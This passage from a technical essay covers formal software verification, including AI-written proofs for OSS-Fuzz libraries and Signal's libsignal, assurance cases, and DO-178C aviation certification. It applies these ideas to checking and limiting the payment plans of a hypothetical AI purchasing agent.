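Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. The same missing "exactly once" requirement let the purchasing agent pay twice for a desk, although IronFleet's code happened to handle repeated requests correctly.

The location of the 16 bugs is more informative than their number, which comes from three research prototypes and doesn't give a rate that anyone can apply elsewhere. The researchers also looked for errors in the protocols and found none. They then built a tool for testing the edges of the verified part, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The buffer overflow that fuzzing exposed beneath the verified compression library lean-zip fits the same pattern.

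For the purchasing agent, the equivalent boundary is the code that turns "pay A 400 euros" into a message to the bank and interprets the reply. A tester would learn more by making a fake bank send an incomplete reply, or the same reply twice, than by having the checker recompute the sum of 400, 350 and 200.

### Proving that 123 libraries don't crash

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

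All the libraries are enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzz test needs an entry point, a short program that passes arbitrary bytes to the library. If no input causes a crash, the developers still don't know whether an untried input would. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer can try more than a negligible fraction of them.

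Anthropic and Theorem converted these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked them. The work covered 239 entry points and took a few weeks.

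The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) on the technology site OpenNET. One program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parsing library.

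The choice of property made this scale possible. People had already written the entry points for another purpose, and hardly anyone disputes that a program shouldn't crash, so the usual difficulties with specifications almost disappeared. However, a library that gets every answer wrong but exits normally also satisfies the theorem, unless the test contains an assertion about the answer. OpenNET also reports a more demanding proof, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its compression format.

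The theorems are about a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with one thread, a fixed memory budget and all the supporting code built into the program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries in other conditions. Their computers have x86 or ARM processors, and their programs load a different C library, glibc, when they start. The proof therefore doesn't cover the machine code on an ordinary laptop. A bug that Claude fixed in the source code is gone everywhere, but the guarantee against further bugs doesn't automatically carry over.

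The figure of 239 also counts only successes, so it doesn't show how often an attempt succeeds. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets it could not prove.

Leip describes work by two security companies, Zellic and V12, on the x86 version of the problem. The routine that compares two pieces of text shows why this version is harder. In the simpler C library that Anthropic used, the routine needs 14 RISC-V instructions with 4 branches. The version that glibc selects on the companies' test processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and glibc runs it before the program's own code begins.

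The theorem covers a complete run of one small program, from when Linux loads it until it exits. It assumes that the processor is the same model as the development machine's, that the kernel never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes. It allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, but any run that gets past this stage must end in the specified way. "Proved for every run" is an accurate description of the theorem, but a reader who saw only that description would not expect the theorem to allow a crash.

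### Proving that Signal keeps messages secret

Google DeepMind chose a property that is much harder to state. In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reported proofs about the compiled code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol used by the messaging app Signal and other apps.

The properties include authentication, which means nobody can impersonate the other person. Forward secrecy means someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means the conversation becomes private again after such a theft, once the two phones have exchanged fresh keys.

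Cryptographers prove such properties in two ways. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the key. A computational proof allows the attacker to calculate and guess, and shows that the chance of success is tiny if certain mathematical problems are hard. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, while a symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the opening handshake against a future quantum computer.

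DeepMind divided the work much as a careful company would for plan certificates. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents wrote the proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. This produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, although the summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's (2026) announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, gives the figure as "over three million".

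People have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, but they don't have to read the proof, whatever its length. A reviewer who read 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or more than six working weeks, to get through those lines, which is practical for software that protects millions of conversations.

The proofs apply to a small command-line program, linked with libsignal, that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. They don't cover key generation, so if a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read the messages without contradicting any theorem. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) also lists group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, and side channels such as timing as excluded.

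To test whether the theorems could detect real faults, the team put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program and proved that each version violated a symbolic security theorem. Two bugs are a small sample, but the test rules out the worst failure, a theorem so weak that the broken program satisfies it too. The agents flagged about 1 per cent of the code for closer human review. The project took four weeks.

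### What cheap proofs change

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change the economics of verification. If proofs become cheap, people can verify far more software, and they can ask an AI system to prove its code correct instead of reviewing the code. Kleppmann considers proof-writing one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. In 2026 researchers found soundness bugs in Lean, which can let a checker accept an invalid proof. These bugs weaken the argument but don't refute it.

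When proofs take little effort to produce, it becomes practical to verify the compiled program instead of the source code. The proof is much longer, but the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Leip argues that this trade is justified because no human needs to read the proof, whereas people do have to examine whatever is still trusted. For the same reason, it is practical for developers to prove a modest property of a great many programs, as Anthropic did.

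Maintenance should also get easier. Changing a line of verified code can break hundreds of lines of proof, which used to be a reason to leave the code alone. If an agent can repair the proof overnight, developers can keep improving the program.

Even an unfinished proof can be useful. Tolmach and Klaus recount that Boris Cherny, who leads the programming tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model formalise some software components. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed fixes. As with Specula, a reproducible bug is real even if the formal model contains mistakes.

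People still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue shared by several parts of a program. The proof might show that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one stalled user can't block the others. Someone also has to decide whether memory can run out and which operations run without interruption. Each combination of answers gives a different theorem, and a prover can work on any of them.

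Similar questions arise for the purchasing agent. If a supplier refunds 200 euros, may the agent spend that money again? Does the 1,000-euro limit apply per month or per project? A language model can suggest answers, but models often make mistakes when they turn such rules into formulas, and only the company knows which answer it wants.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) writes that AI has already made formal verification mainstream. He is optimistic about the technique, but the words "formally verified" alone give him little confidence in a system because people use them for so many different things. For example, the proofs about Signal and the no-crash proofs both cover compiled code and passed a proof checker, but the Signal proofs concern secrecy against an attacker, while the no-crash proofs concern whether a program exits normally.

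### Verified software and certified plans

A plan certificate and a verified kernel can use the same logic and even the same proof assistant. Most of the differences come from how people use them:

| | Verified software | Certified plan |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Years, with updates | Seconds to weeks |
| How stable the specification is | Changes occasionally, and serves every user | Standing rules last, but each task adds its own details |
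| How well people can model the environment | Fairly well, because processors and file formats have detailed manuals | Unevenly, because suppliers, websites and banks change without notice |
| Who reviews the specification | Specialists, often over years, and outside researchers | Usually a manager, with an expert for the shared rules |
| How often the proof is reused | On every run of the same program | Usually once |
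| What happens after an error | Developers correct the program and everyone can install the new version | The company corrects the rules for later plans, but may not be able to undo this one |

Reuse has the largest effect on cost. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to review a specification, at 60 euros an hour. The review costs 2,400 euros, which is less than a cent per device for a kernel that runs on a million devices. For a single plan worth 950 euros, the review would cost more than twice what the plan is worth. But if the company writes the specification once and uses it for 10,000 plans, the review costs 24 cents per plan.

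The practical answer is to treat the lasting parts of the system as software and keep the part that is new each time very small. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes doing this with "capability modules", each of which packages a tool with its model, its guarantees and the conditions that outside services must meet. A payment module could serve contracts with different budgets and goals, so specialists could spend weeks on it, as they do on a kernel. The certificate for the three payments would then need only a few lines of arithmetic.

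Short-lived plans also have an advantage over a verified kernel, which has to be correct on every input it will ever receive. The purchasing plan passes through only four recorded states, and a mistake in it affects one company once. A mistake in a shared module is more like a compiler bug, because every plan that uses the module inherits it.

### Putting all the evidence into one argument

No proof covers a whole working system, so engineers use an assurance case to combine proofs with tests, promises from suppliers and judgement. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It starts from a claim, such as "the agent will not lose the company more than 1,000 euros", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that people can examine. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case.

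The labels in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suit this kind of argument. Part of a case for the purchasing agent might look like this:

| Claim | Label | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved payments never exceed 1,000 euros | Proof | The checker accepted the certificate |
| The provider never charges more than a card's limit | Assigned responsibility | The provider accepts liability for any excess |
| A forged email can't redirect a payment | Mitigation | An employee telephones the supplier before the first payment to a new account |
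| A supplier may go bankrupt after receiving payment | Accepted risk | The finance director accepts a loss of up to 400 euros |

The labels keep people from giving every row the same weight. Only the first row has a proof. The phone call makes fraud less likely, but the employee might call a number from the forged email. In the last row, the company has done nothing to reduce the risk, and the entry records who accepted it.

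The rows also depend on each other. If the provider withdraws its promise about card limits, the proof in the first row remains valid but no longer supports the claim about the company's losses. A reviewer who works down from the overall claim can see this, but would miss it in a folder of separate certificates.

An assurance case can be badly wrong when the people writing it already believe its conclusion. In 2006, a year after its safety case was finished, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, and had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". People had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

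A company could make the same mistake with an agent that has behaved well for a year. It helps to assign someone to find flaws in the safety case, and to treat any unresolved row as a reason not to start.

### How aviation approves software

Aviation regulators rely more on a standard set of objectives for how developers work than on an argument written for one system. The main standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by how serious the effects of a failure could be. Level A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, has 71 objectives. Level D, for minor effects, has 26, and level E has none.

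Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that cover it. For many level A objectives, someone other than the author must check the work. The regulator or its delegates examine the plans, reviews and test records. Whenever the developers change the software, they must repeat the affected work.

Level A also has a demanding rule for testing decisions in the code. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the payment software pays if the supplier is approved and either the amount is at most 300 euros or a manager has agreed. Four tests are enough:

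| Supplier approved? | At most 300 euros? | Manager agreed? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the supplier's approval, the first and third only in the amount, and the last two only in the manager's agreement. Pairs like these would be a good minimum for testing any rule in a specification, and a solver could generate the rows automatically.

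None of this proves that the software is correct. A team could meet every objective and still leave a bug that no test triggers. But the process checks things that a proof leaves out, such as whether somebody reviewed the requirements and whether the version on the aircraft is the one the team tested. DO-333, a supplement to the standard, also lets developers use formal proofs in place of some tests, and Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs for software on its A380.

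Following a process can't guarantee good requirements either. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, but Boeing had relied on one sensor at a time and had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. A valid proof that the code met those requirements would not have prevented either crash.

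Certification of this kind takes months or years, so it can't apply to a plan an agent produced seconds ago. It could apply to the checker, the payment module and the procedure for changing the rules. A company might also adopt the levels and require independent review of the specification only when a bad plan could do serious harm.

### What carries over to plans

The seL4 project publishes its assumptions next to its theorem, and of all formal verification practices, this one carries over most easily to plan certificates. If a certificate lists the assumption "the bank charges no fee", an accountant can object before the transfer.

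For the same reason that it helps to prove things about compiled code, both the check and the hash of an approved plan should cover the exact message that will go to the bank. Otherwise, the software that converts the plan into that message has to be trusted, like an unverified compiler.

DeepMind's test with old bugs is easy to copy. A company can keep a file of every plan that has caused a loss, such as the one that paid twice for a desk, and require each new version of the specification to reject them all. It can also add other companies' accidents. The file stops old failures from returning when somebody edits a rule, but it won't reveal new kinds of failure.

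Anthropic's choice of a property that needs almost no interpretation is also worth copying. Two people would apply rules like "never send the same payment instruction twice" and "never pay an account less than a day old" in the same way, but they might disagree about what "buy responsibly" requires. Companies can start with a dozen rules of the first kind and leave the rest to human approval.

CompCert earned much of its reputation because outsiders spent years trying to break the same program. A purchasing plan can't be tested for that long because it is in use for only a few hours. Only the parts that last, such as the checker, can get such long testing. For example, the company could generate millions of random plans and compare the checker's verdicts with those of a second checker.

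Formal verification relies on a stable environment, which AI-generated plans don't have unless someone has built one. A processor's manual will still describe the same chip next year, but a supplier's website can change at any time. The models behind plan certificates therefore need expiry dates and regular comparison with actual outcomes.

Software errors are also often easier to recover from than purchasing errors. If someone finds a compiler bug in March, a corrected version in April protects every program that developers compile with it from then on, but a new rule for the agent in April doesn't recover the 400 euros it paid for the second desk. The company has to limit the possible loss before a plan's first action runs, through low card limits, delayed transfers or a small first order, because it may not be able to undo the action afterwards.
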